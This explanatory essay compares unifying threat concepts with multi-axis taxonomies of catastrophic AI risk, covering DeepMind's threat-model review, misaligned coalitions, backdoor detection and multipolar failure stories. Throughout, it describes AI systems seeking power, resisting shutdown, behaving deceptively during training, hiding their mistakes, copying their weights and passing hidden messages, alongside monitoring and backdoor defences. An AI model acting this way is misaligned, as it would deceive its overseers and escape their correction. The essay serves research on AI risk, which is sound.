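# Does AI Risk Need a Single Unifying Threat Concept?

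## What is a unifying threat concept, and what is the alternative?

Researchers who study how AI could cause a catastrophe disagree about how to organize the risks. Some use a unifying threat concept, a single idea that they think covers all or most serious AI risks. They use it to explain those risks, rank them and decide what to do about them. The usual candidates are misalignment, power-seeking and loss of control. Others prefer a multi-axis taxonomy, which classifies each risk by several independent questions instead of giving it one label. Each question is an axis with its own list of possible answers. For example, "Did anyone intend the harm?" might allow "yes", "no" and "unclear".

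An imagined future shows the difference. Companies replace their staff with AI systems, one department at a time, because the systems cost less. Governments come to depend on taxes from AI firms rather than taxes on wages, so officials have less reason to listen to voters. No system disobeys its operators, and nobody plans the result. After a few decades, most people cannot earn a living and have no practical way to reverse the change.

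Someone using a single label would call this loss of control, because people used to steer the economy and the state and now cannot. They would group it with a very different story, in which a powerful AI system escapes from a laboratory and resists every attempt to shut it down. In both stories, humans end up unable to correct what AI is doing. They would naturally then look for a remedy that serves both, such as keeping people able to overrule AI systems.

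*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) scores nearly the same scenario on six axes. It rates intent as "unintentional", polarity (whether one agent or many bring about the harm) as "multi-agent", and linearity as "non-linear", since small disruptions pile up until some critical event tips society into catastrophe. It rates the other three axes (entity, competency and order) as "variable". These ratings give the scenario much less in common with the escaped system, which is a single agent that engineers might stop at the source. Because the economic scenario has no such source, much of the risk has to be managed downstream, in how society adopts AI and whether people can still meet their basic needs.

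Neither description gets a fact wrong. They differ over which other dangers the scenario resembles, and therefore over where to look for help.

### The basic terms

Misuse means people deliberately using AI to cause harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, gives the example of a hacker who attacks critical infrastructure with an AI system's help.

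Misalignment means an AI system pursuing something other than what its developers or users intend. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, uses this case to show how a system can learn the wrong lesson from its training. Shah and colleagues use the word more strictly, requiring that the system in some sense know that its developer did not intend the harm. If an AI agent burns out a power line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance, they call that a mistake rather than misalignment.

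Structural risk is harm that arises from incentives and interactions among many actors, with no single culprit or faulty system. If AI makes surveillance cheap, governments and companies all have reason to do more of it, and privacy shrinks although nobody intended that. Shah and colleagues count a harm as structural if changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have been enough to prevent it.

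Power-seeking means an AI system acquiring resources and influence because these help with almost any goal. A system told to run a profitable business might hoard computing power without being asked to. It might also resist shutdown, again without being asked, because it can't earn money once it is off. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) puts this behaviour at the centre of what he considers the main argument for worrying about misaligned AI.

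Loss of control means that people can no longer direct or correct AI systems, though definitions vary in breadth. Bengio and colleagues define it as scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. An example would be a system that had copied itself onto servers beyond its developers' reach. They separately describe "passive" loss of control, in which people lose control by relying on AI for too many decisions. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control more broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it.

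The imagined future above is called gradual disempowerment. People lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them, without any sudden takeover. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen with no hostile AI and no single transformative advance in capabilities.

These terms overlap because they describe different aspects of a risk. Misuse is about a person's intention, misalignment is about a system's goals, and power-seeking is about a system's behaviour. Structural risk is about how the cause is spread across many actors. Loss of control and gradual disempowerment are outcomes. Several of the terms can therefore apply to the same event. Bengio and colleagues point out that someone might deliberately instruct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that humans should have less control.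 That would be misuse leading to loss of control, with the system doing exactly what its user wanted.

People who favour several axes start from this overlap, while those who favour one concept tend to start from the fact that some of the same terms describe steps in a causal chain. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premises as such a chain: some capable systems develop goals that conflict with human goals, they seek power to achieve their goals, and humanity permanently loses its own power as a result.

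### Two senses of "threat model"

A threat model is an account of the particular steps by which AI could lead to a catastrophe. Not everyone uses the phrase this way, and the difference matters for the dispute. In an "ask me anything" session on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical work on AI safety, somebody asked the alignment researcher Paul Christiano why so few concrete threat models existed in writing. Christiano replied that he thought of a threat model as a model of the whole space of threats, which everyone can make for themselves, and not as one item on a short list. Rohin Shah answered that he used the term for each piece a researcher gets by dividing up that space. He compared this with computer security, where an analyst picks a set of capabilities that an attacker might have and plans against those.

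A researcher can treat power-seeking as one part of AI risk or as a concept that covers all of it. Only someone who takes the second view, and so believes that the other parts fall under power-seeking, holds a unifying threat concept. Studying it as one part is only a decision about what to work on. The two views are easy to confuse because people who hold either one may spend their careers on the same problem.

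Different threat models can lead to the same outcome. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews several that end in loss of control. In one, by Cotra, ordinary training methods inadvertently produce misaligned systems. In another, by Aguirre, the danger comes from a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence.

The choice of piece also seems to shape research. In the same exchange with Christiano, the researcher Neel Nanda contrasted people who fear a world run by AI systems that humans cannot understand with people who fear a single system that maximizes a subtly wrong objective. He thought these different fears lead to different research interests. Christiano guessed that concrete accounts are rare because anything concrete is almost certain to be wrong, so writers retreat to vaguer, more abstract stories that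 have a better chance of being true. A unifying concept involves the same trade-off on a larger scale, since it can cover more cases by specifying fewer details about any of them.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

The dispute grew out of an older, simpler division of AI risks into misuse and accidents, which *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) described as the prevailing approach at the time. Misuse includes faking video for political disruption or converting drones into mobile bombs. Accidents are harms from AI systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes.

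Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories focus attention on the last step in a causal chain, the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. Policy then focuses on that step too, with ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culprits. Their counterexample was the European railway network before the First World War, which worked as designed and which nobody misused. On one prominent interpretation, which historians still debate, its interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilizing their armies, and this helped cause the war and widen it.

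They called the missing element structure, meaning the environment and incentives within which people act. Their test is to imagine changing the behaviour of one agent, such as a malicious user or a careless engineer, and ask whether the risk would fall much. If it would not, the cause is structural. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

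On their account, AI and structure affect each other. AI could, for example, weaken nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. Better data processing might let one state track another's submarines and missile launchers closely enough to destroy them first. Even a state with purely defensive motives would then feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis, and the resulting war need not involve any AI system. Structure can also cause harms that look like ordinary accidents. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared an oversensitive car would compare badly with competitors' vehicles, and they were under pressure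 to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Better engineering might have helped, but so might different incentives, and someone who classifies the crash as a "technical accident" has no reason to consider those.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe asked for a structural perspective to complement the accident and misuse perspectives, rather than a third category of risk. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Whittlestone and a co-author stress that analysts can examine any risk for structural causes, including risks already classed as accidents or misuse. If they are right, structure works better as a question to ask about every risk than as a category for some of them. A set of such questions is already a rough multi-axis taxonomy.

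The division of AI risk into two categories is still used despite criticism. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that the Korean company NAVER sorts the harms that people worry about into "loss of control" and "misuse". *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* criticizes the division and also argues that "accident" is the wrong word for negligence.

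### What a way of organizing risks has to do

People expect any such scheme to help with at least five tasks, each with different requirements: explaining the danger to outsiders, ranking risks, dividing up research, writing rules, and revealing gaps.

An explanation for outsiders has to be short enough to remember, which favours a single story. Ranking risks requires categories with clear boundaries. As Whittlestone and a co-author observe, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural if "structural" is a perspective that applies to every risk. One can still ask how much structural causes contribute to a given risk, or how far changing people's incentives would reduce it.

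Overlapping categories cause less trouble for dividing research than for adding up risk. Shah and colleagues sort AI risk into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks according to which countermeasures work, and they state that these areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. A misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it steal its own model weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) belongs to two areas. A research team can apply the countermeasures from both, but someone adding up the risk in each area would count the case twice.

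Rules need terms that different readers understand in the same way, which is hard to achieve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "systemic risks" to mean risks that arise from how AI changes behaviour, organizations and society, rather than directly from what AI systems can do. The European Union's AI Act uses the same term for risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, which is nearly the opposite.

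How well a concept or taxonomy reveals gaps depends on its coverage, the share of known risks it has a place for. Any scheme can reach high coverage by adding an "other" category, but such a category doesn't help people know what to look for. Detail within the categories also matters. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* faults NAVER's framework for covering biological and chemical dangers but not nuclear or radiological ones, for omitting manipulation and AI-driven AI research, and for not subdividing loss of control.

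A scheme that does one of these jobs well may do another badly, so each job needs its own test. Success at explaining the danger is no evidence that a scheme can rank dangers or find the ones everyone has missed.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Arguments for a unifying threat concept often slide between claims that call for quite different evidence.

One version of the unifying threat concept holds that all serious AI risks have a common cause. This is an empirical claim, and a single clear counterexample would refute it. The nuclear case is an obvious candidate because the AI may do exactly what its operators want.

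Another claim is that one risk outweighs the rest. This can be true even if the risks share no causes, just as one disease can kill more people in a country than all others combined without causing them. Carlsmith estimated in 2021 that there was a roughly 5 per cent chance of power-seeking AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2070. Supporting the claim that this risk outweighs misuse or structural risk would require similar estimates for those.

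The last is that one label is useful. "Cancer" covers many diseases with many causes, and it is still a good word for raising money and organizing hospitals, though a poor one for choosing a drug. A single label for AI risk could likewise be useful for some purposes and not others. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) keeps misalignment and misuse as separate variables in its model of catastrophe, on the ground that merging them would obscure their different causes and opportunities to intervene. That is a good reason to keep them apart when designing safeguards, but it has little bearing on which word to use when explaining AI risk briefly to a voter.

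## What is the argument for organizing AI risk around one concept?

The argument for a unifying threat concept is mainly about where to direct effort. Written out as premises and a conclusion, it runs:

1. Many scenarios in which AI causes a catastrophe have the same cause, or the same measure would help to prevent them.
2. People who work on these scenarios separately tend to overlook what they have in common, or to build the same defence twice.
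3. A name for the common element makes it easier to notice, study and fund.
4. Researchers and funders should therefore organize their work around that element.

Suppose one team at an AI company watches for users who want help making a pathogen, and another watches for AI agents that try to copy themselves off the company's servers. Both teams need to record what the models do, pick out suspicious records and have somebody on call to act on them. If they notice the overlap, they can build one system instead of two.

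That is a good reason to share a logging system, but it doesn't show that the pathogen and the escaping agent are the same kind of danger. Chlorinating a city's water protects people from both cholera and typhoid, yet the two diseases are caused by different bacteria and require different vaccines. Risks with a shared cause may also need different remedies. Competition might push companies both to skip safety tests and to replace their staff with AI, but a law requiring the tests wouldn't stop companies from replacing staff.

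Anyone proposing a unifying concept has to say what AI risk scenarios share and how much useful work depends on it. Of three proposals from the past few years, one identifies the shared element as a mechanism, another as a kind of actor, and the third as harm itself.

### A shared mechanism: misaligned power-seeking

In November 2022, safety researchers at DeepMind reviewed ten threat models for misaligned AI, sorted them, and looked for one that they all found plausible. They wanted to help researchers think of useful projects and choose among them, according to DeepMind's *Clarifying AI X-risk*, the post that summarizes the work. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.)

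DeepMind's researchers sorted each threat model by its technical cause and by the path from that cause to catastrophe. One cause was specification gaming, in which the feedback during training rewards the wrong behaviour. For example, a model trained to win human approval might learn to play down evidence of its own mistakes. The other was goal misgeneralization, in which a system behaves well on its training data but competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations, like the coin-collecting agent that kept returning to the coin's old spot. The border between these causes is partly a matter of convention. The researchers called feedback good only if it rewards exactly what a competent, well-motivated AI would do. They conceded that under this rule, a single bad data point among a huge number makes a failure count as specification gaming, even if that point made no difference.

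On the other axis, a threat model could lead to catastrophe through misaligned power-seeking, or through complicated interactions between AI systems that people depend on and cannot easily switch off. The ten threat models were distributed as follows:

| Path to catastrophe | Specification gaming | Both causes | Goal misgeneralization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned power-seeking | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Interaction of multiple systems | 2 | 0 | 0 |

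Eight of the ten involved power-seeking, so the team concluded that alignment researchers agree more than their disputes suggest. Those researchers still disagree about how hard alignment is and what would count as solving it.

The team then asked which threat model would be the most likely explanation if misaligned AI had already caused an existential catastrophe. In their answer, developers scale up existing kinds of models and fine-tune them with human feedback, without needing many more fundamental innovations. Training produces a system that compares possible plans by their outcomes and picks the best by a measure nobody intended. The system seeks power, and developers don't notice because it is deceptively aligned, meaning it behaves well in training so that it can act differently later. Influential people don't understand the warning signs, and society responds too weakly.

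Given the trade-off Christiano described between being concrete and being right, a detail is worth including only if it appears in most of the likely catastrophes and gives researchers something to work on. Deceptive alignment may meet both conditions. A system that conceals its aims has, in some sense, information that its developers lack, and a method for extracting that information would help against every scenario that depends on concealment.

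The agreement is narrower than "eight out of ten" suggests, because the team reviewed only the most popular writings on misaligned AI in which the main source of risk was technical rather than poor human decisions about using AI. Such a review can show that alignment researchers share a story, but not that most AI risk follows it. Some of the sorting also required judgement. The accompanying *Threat Model Literature Review* places one of Christiano's accounts under interacting systems. In that account, society gradually loses control because AI systems optimize for whatever is easy to measure. Christiano's later comments suggest that he imagined power-seeking in that story too, but the reviewers analysed a version without it, partly because that version differed most from the other accounts.

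The other exception was Critch's "Production Web", in which companies automate one job after another because those that don't are outcompeted. Eventually a network of automated firms uses up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need. The outcome is the same whichever firm automates first, so Critch recommended working on the competitive pressure instead of on any particular system. Commenters replied that such a failure would no longer threaten humanity's existence if each AI system were properly aligned with the people it serves. If so, alignment work covers this case too, even though no single system in it seeks power. But if Critch is right that aligning each system isn't enough, a concept centred on the individual system would lead people to work on the wrong problem.

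A broad threat concept can also be harder to turn into research. The *Threat Model Literature Review* lists it as a strength of Carlsmith's power-seeking account that it encapsulates many other threat models, but adds that this could also be a weakness because specificity is important. Carlsmith doesn't describe how the dangerous systems would come to exist, and the reviewers found it hard to derive concrete research questions from his account. They thought an account by the researcher Richard Ngo was easier to approach with experiments because it describes a particular kind of deep learning system. In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Shah divides a threat model into a development model of how people get to powerful AI and a risk model of how that AI leads to catastrophe. Power-seeking by itself supplies only a risk model, which helps researchers find solutions, but they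 also need a development model to make sure those solutions apply to real systems.

The team used a two-axis grid to find its unifying story. The grid had empty cells because nobody in the sample had described a catastrophe in which goal misgeneralization leads to harm through interacting systems, and the team said it would like to see one described. *Cheat sheet of AI X-risk* calls the grid's classification inadequate because it blurs differences between the technical causes in some of the threat models.

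The review is now mainly of historical interest. A researcher who uses it in talks on alignment later endorsed the consensus model again, but was unsure how likely deceptive alignment was in large language models. Google DeepMind itself now divides risk more broadly than the review did. Its policy for severe risks, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), lists misuse alongside a combined category of AI-driven AI research and misalignment.

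### A shared kind of actor: misaligned coalitions

The 2022 review left misuse out. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on his research at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. He offered the idea as a provocation after noticing that the other speakers disagreed about how many types of AI risk there were but all included those two.

Ngo starts from the shift from tools to agents. A person who misuses a tool carries out the harmful act themselves, whereas misusing an agent mostly means giving it an order, which it then carries out on its own. A misaligned agent might do the same things without the order. Ngo therefore sees misuse and misalignment as identical in many ways except at the very start, which may not be the best place to divide threats.

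He supported this with pairs of technical problems:

- Developers who fear misalignment monitor what AI systems do, while those who fear misuse monitor what users do with them. Much of the infrastructure is the same.
- A deceptively aligned model might suddenly change its behaviour in certain circumstances. So might a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that somebody has planted in it. Either way, developers need to find the inputs that set off the change.
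- AI systems might pass each other secret messages inside ordinary-looking text. Users already write jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training. In both cases the question is whether an input can make an AI do something bad.

Monitoring for misuse and monitoring for misalignment overlap only partly. Shah and colleagues sort risks by countermeasure and, unlike Ngo, keep misuse and misalignment separate. Their plans for both include monitoring and access controls, but vetting customers doesn't stop a model from misbehaving with honest ones. They also warn that using a monitor's findings to train a misaligned model could teach it to hide the behaviour instead of dropping it. A team that monitors only users doesn't face this problem. Google DeepMind's framework makes a similar division. Protecting model weights from theft or tampering generally helps with both kinds of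 risk, but the safeguards for using a model differ. The company requires misuse safeguards only when it releases a model to outsiders. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it also requires safeguards for high-risk uses inside the company.

Researchers have examined the backdoor pair most closely. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* treats a deceptively aligned model as a special kind of backdoored model, with ordinary training in the role of the attacker. It studies this as a mathematical game. The attacker first chooses an original function *f*. A trigger input is then picked at random, which gives the defender a chance. Next, the attacker chooses a backdoored function *f\**, which must disagree with *f* on the trigger but may disagree on at most a small fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either *f* with a random input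 or *f\** with the trigger, and has to tell which.

A defender with unlimited computing power can win with high confidence exactly when ε is small compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension, a measure of how many examples it takes to learn functions of that kind. A neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters, so with a billion-parameter model, the defender can win only if the model misbehaves on far fewer than one input in a billion. ARC thinks deceptive alignment would probably meet that condition, because more frequent misbehaviour would show up during training and be removed.

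One winning strategy is to train several new models on the suspect model's answers and raise an alarm when the suspect's answer differs from the majority's. This works because the new models' training data is unlikely to include the randomly chosen trigger, so they learn the original behaviour. A deceptively aligned model, however, reasons about when to defect, so its trigger isn't random, and training new models could reproduce whatever made the first one deceptive. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no defender with realistic computing power can detect much better than by guessing. Developers worried about deceptive alignment, by contrast, can inspect the whole training process, which may give them enough information to find the trigger. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), the paper behind the post, suggests that a method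 would transfer well if it could spot how a model worked out that it was in training. Comparing the two problems is therefore a good source of ideas, but a defence that works on one may fail on the other.

The comparison between secret messages and jailbreaks looks even weaker. A jailbreak has to overcome a model's training to refuse. If two misaligned systems are already disposed to cooperate, their messages meet no such resistance, so making models better at refusing wouldn't stop them.

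Ngo argues that the right policy on bioweapons depends on who is likely to use them. People usually treat bioweapons as a misuse problem, in which terrorists use an openly released model to make a pathogen, and the natural response is to restrict such releases. Ngo pointed out that military programmes have probably been behind most of the worst bioweapons. States would have capable AI and use it for attack whether or not anyone published it, so somebody who mainly fears states might want more open models, because these help defenders. A misaligned AI also poses a different threat on a lone server in the Bahamas than it does when a company has deployed it to a million people or when it is in use throughout a major military.

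Ngo proposed talking about misaligned coalitions, which are groups of humans and AIs "attempting to grab power in illegitimate ways". The humans might be in charge, or the AIs might be, or it might be unclear. Ngo thought that most technical and governance work doesn't need to settle who is in charge.

The best support for treating human and AI power grabs together comes from work on coups. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) compare a scenario in which misaligned superhuman AI seizes power for itself with one in which it seizes power for a small group that controls it. They argue that their detailed scenarios apply almost unchanged to both cases, as do many countermeasures, such as auditing models for hidden loyalties and stopping insiders from tampering with training. They also suggest working out coup scenarios to help develop better AI takeover scenarios, since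 there is a large literature on coups to draw on.

Even so, Davidson and colleagues need the distinction between AI-enabled coups and AI takeover. They consider coups comparable in importance to takeover but much more neglected, a comparison they could not make if the two were merged into one category. Some of their recommendations also depend on whether the danger comes from people or from the AI itself. They want several independent parties to have access to powerful AI, so that no small group has it exclusively. That would do little good if the AI were misaligned and all the parties were using copies of it. Remedies for one threat can even worsen the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse.

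The bioweapons argument also supports a single concept less than it first appears to. It shows that the right policy depends on the size of the actor, but the new term "misaligned coalition" would cover both terrorists and armies, which would still need different policies. Ngo accepts that coalitions range from small to large. People who fear small ones worry about AI spreading too widely, and people who fear large ones worry about its concentration in too few hands. He hoped that a common frame would stop the AI safety field from splitting into two camps over this. In effect, he replaced the question of whether a human or an AI intends the harm with the question of how powerful the group is. *Evolution of my AI safety threat models* (2026) reached the same conclusion about open models by the opposite approach, placing threats on axes. It kept human and AI sources apart because their goals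 probably differ enough to need different countermeasures.

The definition also doesn't fit some of Ngo's examples. A terrorist group may want to kill people without wanting to rule anyone, and a state laboratory that develops a pathogen isn't necessarily trying to seize power.

Other harms involve no coalition. An AI agent that burns out a power line by mistake isn't grabbing power, and gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone intending it. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes a catastrophe in which several harms, including cyberattacks, disinformation, accidents and unemployment, make one another worse. Bales assumes that no single actor dominates the world and that no AI seeks resources without limit, and argues only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to deserve study. Criminal groups might cause some of the cyberattacks, but nobody has to intend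 the combined result.

How much these gaps matter depends on which harms fall into them. Shah and colleagues expect severe harm from AI mistakes to be much less likely than from misuse or misalignment, because ordinary safety engineering works well when there is no adversary. If so, a concept loses little by leaving mistakes out. They describe structural risks as a much bigger category, in which each risk often needs its own approach. A concept built on adversaries is of little use for addressing those risks.

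### Harm as the common element

A concept could avoid these gaps by not mentioning causes. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the Safety Conception, under which a research project belongs to the field of AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. This defines a field of research, but it also gives everything the field studies a common description. Bias, invasions of privacy, AI-assisted terrorism and takeover by misaligned AI all count as harms of this kind.

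Many researchers would agree with this definition, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that in practice the field often works with a different one. They borrow a distinction from philosophy between the manifest concept, which people believe they are using, and the operative concept, which actually determines how they apply a word. They find a narrower operative concept in mission statements and introductory texts, including one by Ngo from 2020, that present AI safety as mainly or only about catastrophic risks from future systems. They call this the Catastrophic Conception.

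Harding and Kirk-Giannini use conceptual engineering, which asks what concept people ought to have instead of what a word currently means. The method is to state what a concept is for and then judge candidates by how well they serve those purposes. They want the concept to explain why the central research programmes of AI safety belong to one field, and to help reduce the harm that AI causes. They think a definition affects harm indirectly, through decisions about which projects get priority and which experts politicians consult.

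They argue that the Catastrophic Conception explains the field badly. Most technical work in AI safety consists of experiments on existing models, and research on making models robust or understanding their inner workings applies to small harms as much as to large ones. Some small and large harms also share a cause. Language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in their training data. Other catastrophic risks, such as AI permanently undermining democracy, are larger versions of problems that researchers on social harms already study, and someone who puts these in separate fields may miss the connection.

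On practical grounds, they compare imagined research communities. One prioritizes projects by how much harm they can be expected to prevent. Another considers only catastrophic harm from future systems, so it gives other harms less priority and leaves out the experts who know about them. They add that work on existing systems is easier to test and assess. Under the Catastrophic Conception, such work counts only if its findings will carry over to future systems. If two papers reported similar experiments, only the one whose authors claimed this would count as AI safety. Companies might also exploit the narrow definition by talking about safety in the distant future while resisting effective regulation now.

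They reject a third candidate, that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, for similar reasons. This view would exclude theoretical work such as Carlsmith's on power-seeking, which doesn't use engineering methods.

The comparison of communities is less decisive than it looks, because its result almost follows from how the broad community is defined. If one group picks projects by how much harm they prevent, no group that follows another rule can be expected to prevent more. It is unclear whether adopting the Safety Conception would make real researchers and funders choose that way, since they might accept the broad definition and keep funding familiar topics. A community with a narrow mission might also achieve more within that mission, because its members share methods and read the same work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini offer reasons to expect benefits from integration, such as broader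 expertise leading to new ideas about catastrophic risks, but no measurements of those benefits.

Another worry is that the concept is so broad that it excludes nothing. Its proponents answer that it excludes plenty of research on the ethics of AI, because the main aim of that research isn't to prevent harm. Some scholars ask whether the power that AI gives an institution is legitimate, or what justice requires for people whom AI has already harmed. Others look for ways AI could help people flourish, for example through new forms of political representation.

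So the concept has a boundary, and it can guide some decisions that conference organizers, AI companies, and funders could make now. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that research on social and catastrophic harms should appear at the same conferences, that AI companies should not keep separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that funders should consider projects that don't mention existential risk.

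The Safety Conception gives much less help with ranking risks. Critics might fear that catastrophic risks would receive less attention under it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on these risks would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it turned out to prevent the most harm. They suspect that it wouldn't, but someone who expects the opposite could adopt the same definition. For example, a funder might be able to afford either a project on toxic output today or one on deception by future systems, but not both. Both are eligible under the definition, so to choose between them, the funder still has to estimate how likely each harm is, how bad it would be and how much the project would reduce it.

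## Can one concept cover the cases that seem to fall outside it?

The Safety Conception covers every kind of harm from AI because it doesn't specify a cause. Power-seeking and misalignment are more informative concepts, so they are open to counterexamples, such as catastrophes in which no AI system seems to grab power or disobey anyone. A defender of either concept can reply that such a catastrophe couldn't happen, or wouldn't be permanent, without power-seeking or misalignment, though this may turn out to be false. A defender can also broaden the meaning of "power-seeking" or "misalignment" to cover any counterexample, but this makes the term less useful.

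### You get what you measure

In 2019 Christiano described a scenario called "You get what you measure". Machine learning is much better at pursuing goals that are easy to score than ones that are hard to score. In this scenario, as AI systems take over more of the economy, people have to give them measurable stand-ins for what they really want. If a system optimizes a stand-in hard enough, the stand-in's flaws grow, possibly to the point of catastrophe.

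People already rely on imperfect measures of what they want. Governments use GDP as a stand-in for prosperity, universities reward citations to encourage good science, and companies maximize profit. The results stay tolerable partly because people notice the damage and change the rules, as governments did when they taxed and restricted pollution. An economy run by AI might be harder to correct because it changes too fast, nobody understands its decisions, or people can no longer do without it.

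When an overview of alignment research listed this scenario separately from power-seeking, a commenter objected that it was a special case of power-seeking. Bad stand-ins threaten humanity's whole future only if people can never replace them. Dependence on AI would keep people using AI, but the commenter saw no reason why it would keep them using badly behaved AI. For example, YouTube's recommendation algorithm at first maximized clicks, and YouTube later changed it to learn from human feedback. For the threat to be permanent, something has to stop people from making repairs like that, and the commenter went through five candidates from an earlier list.

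| What might make the failure permanent | The commenter's answer |
|---|---|
| Short-term incentives and failures of collective action | Without power-seeking AI, these needn't be much worse in hundreds of years than they are now |
| Companies capturing their regulators | The danger is then the companies' bad values, so aligning AI with its developers' intentions is the wrong remedy |
| Genuine ambiguity about how well things are going | Same as for short-term incentives |
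| Dependence on AI and loss of human skills | No long-term problem if people can still find and fix the AI's faults |
| AI systems resisting attempts to take back influence | This is power-seeking |

Another participant agreed that the failure would get locked in mainly through misaligned power-seeking. Without power-seeking, this participant thought, AI might help less with slow, hard-to-measure work such as improving governance, but that would be a missed opportunity rather than an existential risk.

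The answer on lost skills is weak. People who have lost the relevant skills may be unable to find and fix an AI system's faults, so the commenter has assumed that the loss hasn't gone very far. The answer on regulators is fair enough in a debate about whether to work on alignment, and the commenter's conclusion was only about "alignment-relevant" threat models. It is no use to somebody who wants power-seeking by AI to cover AI risk in general. If a company captures its regulators and runs the world badly forever with obedient AI, that is still an AI catastrophe. (Ngo's misaligned coalitions might include it.)

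It is also unclear how much power-seeking depends on an AI wanting power. In a discussion of DeepMind's 2022 review, one participant pointed out that training on human approval already rewards deception directly, so a system can deceive people without a plan for gaining power. Others added that markets would also reward deception. If AI systems that gain influence by misleading people also earn more money, companies will use more of them, whether or not any system intends the result. Calling this power-seeking means dropping part of the usual definition, in which a system acquires influence *because* influence helps with its goals. Researchers who look inside such a system for a plan to gain power might not find one.

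Estimates of the danger differ widely. One sceptic put the chance that this kind of failure leads to an existential catastrophe below 0.1 per cent, arguing that many AI systems with different jobs would check one another. If an AI chief executive let a factory use up too much oxygen, for example, an AI journalist would have good reason to report it. A critic replied that this works only early on, while humans still have real influence over the media and government. After that, AI systems would decide among themselves how oxygen is used. Another critic put the chance of extinction at about 90 per cent. The sceptic later became less sure of the 0.1 per cent upper bound but still thought the risk was small. The sceptic and the critics disagree mostly about whether humans will already have lost power by the time the damage becomes serious. The commenter tried to settle this question with the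 argument about lock-in, which makes power-seeking the most likely explanation of permanent failure, but not the only possible one.

### Failures among many AI systems

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which Critch published in March 2021, tells the Production Web story, in which automated companies use up what humans need to live. A robust agent-agnostic process is one that tends to reach the same outcome whoever carries out each step. Critch's everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people lead at different times, and if someone wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. It can be easier to persuade the whole group not to go to the restaurant than to keep one member away from it.

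Critch thinks competitive pressure could work the same way. He tells several versions of a story that always ends the same way. In one, software replaces managers first. In another, it starts with engineers, and in a third, banks automate themselves to keep up with the companies instead of being bypassed. Critch accepts that one could also tell the story agent by agent, and compares the two descriptions to chemistry and biology as accounts of the human body. He wants people both to give AI systems strong preferences against human extinction and to reduce the pressure to compete.

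In the comments, Christiano asked what had happened to the shareholders. An AI system aligned with a company's owners can invest and compete as hard as any other, and then hand over the proceeds when they ask. If food and oxygen run short, it should work as hard to secure those as it does to secure electricity for its factories. An aligned AI chief executive would also explain to the board what was going wrong.

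Critch replied that the board would have given up those meetings. At first, the AI checks in regularly so that the directors can correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell the AI to carry on without them, perhaps after it has warned them that its decisions will drift from what they want. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement. Christiano thought that such a system was plainly misaligned. To him, an AI that keeps its owners content from day to day while moving further from what they want was a central example of what alignment research is meant to prevent.

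Part of this dispute is about the word "aligned". Critch uses the word as a matter of degree and warns against treating almost perfect as perfect, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. But another commenter raised a factual question about how much work the check-ins take. If a single team could do one in a couple of days, the system is only slightly misaligned, and the problem is competition so intense that companies can't spare even that much time. If a check-in takes a large share of the effort that went into training the system, misalignment is a much bigger part of the problem.

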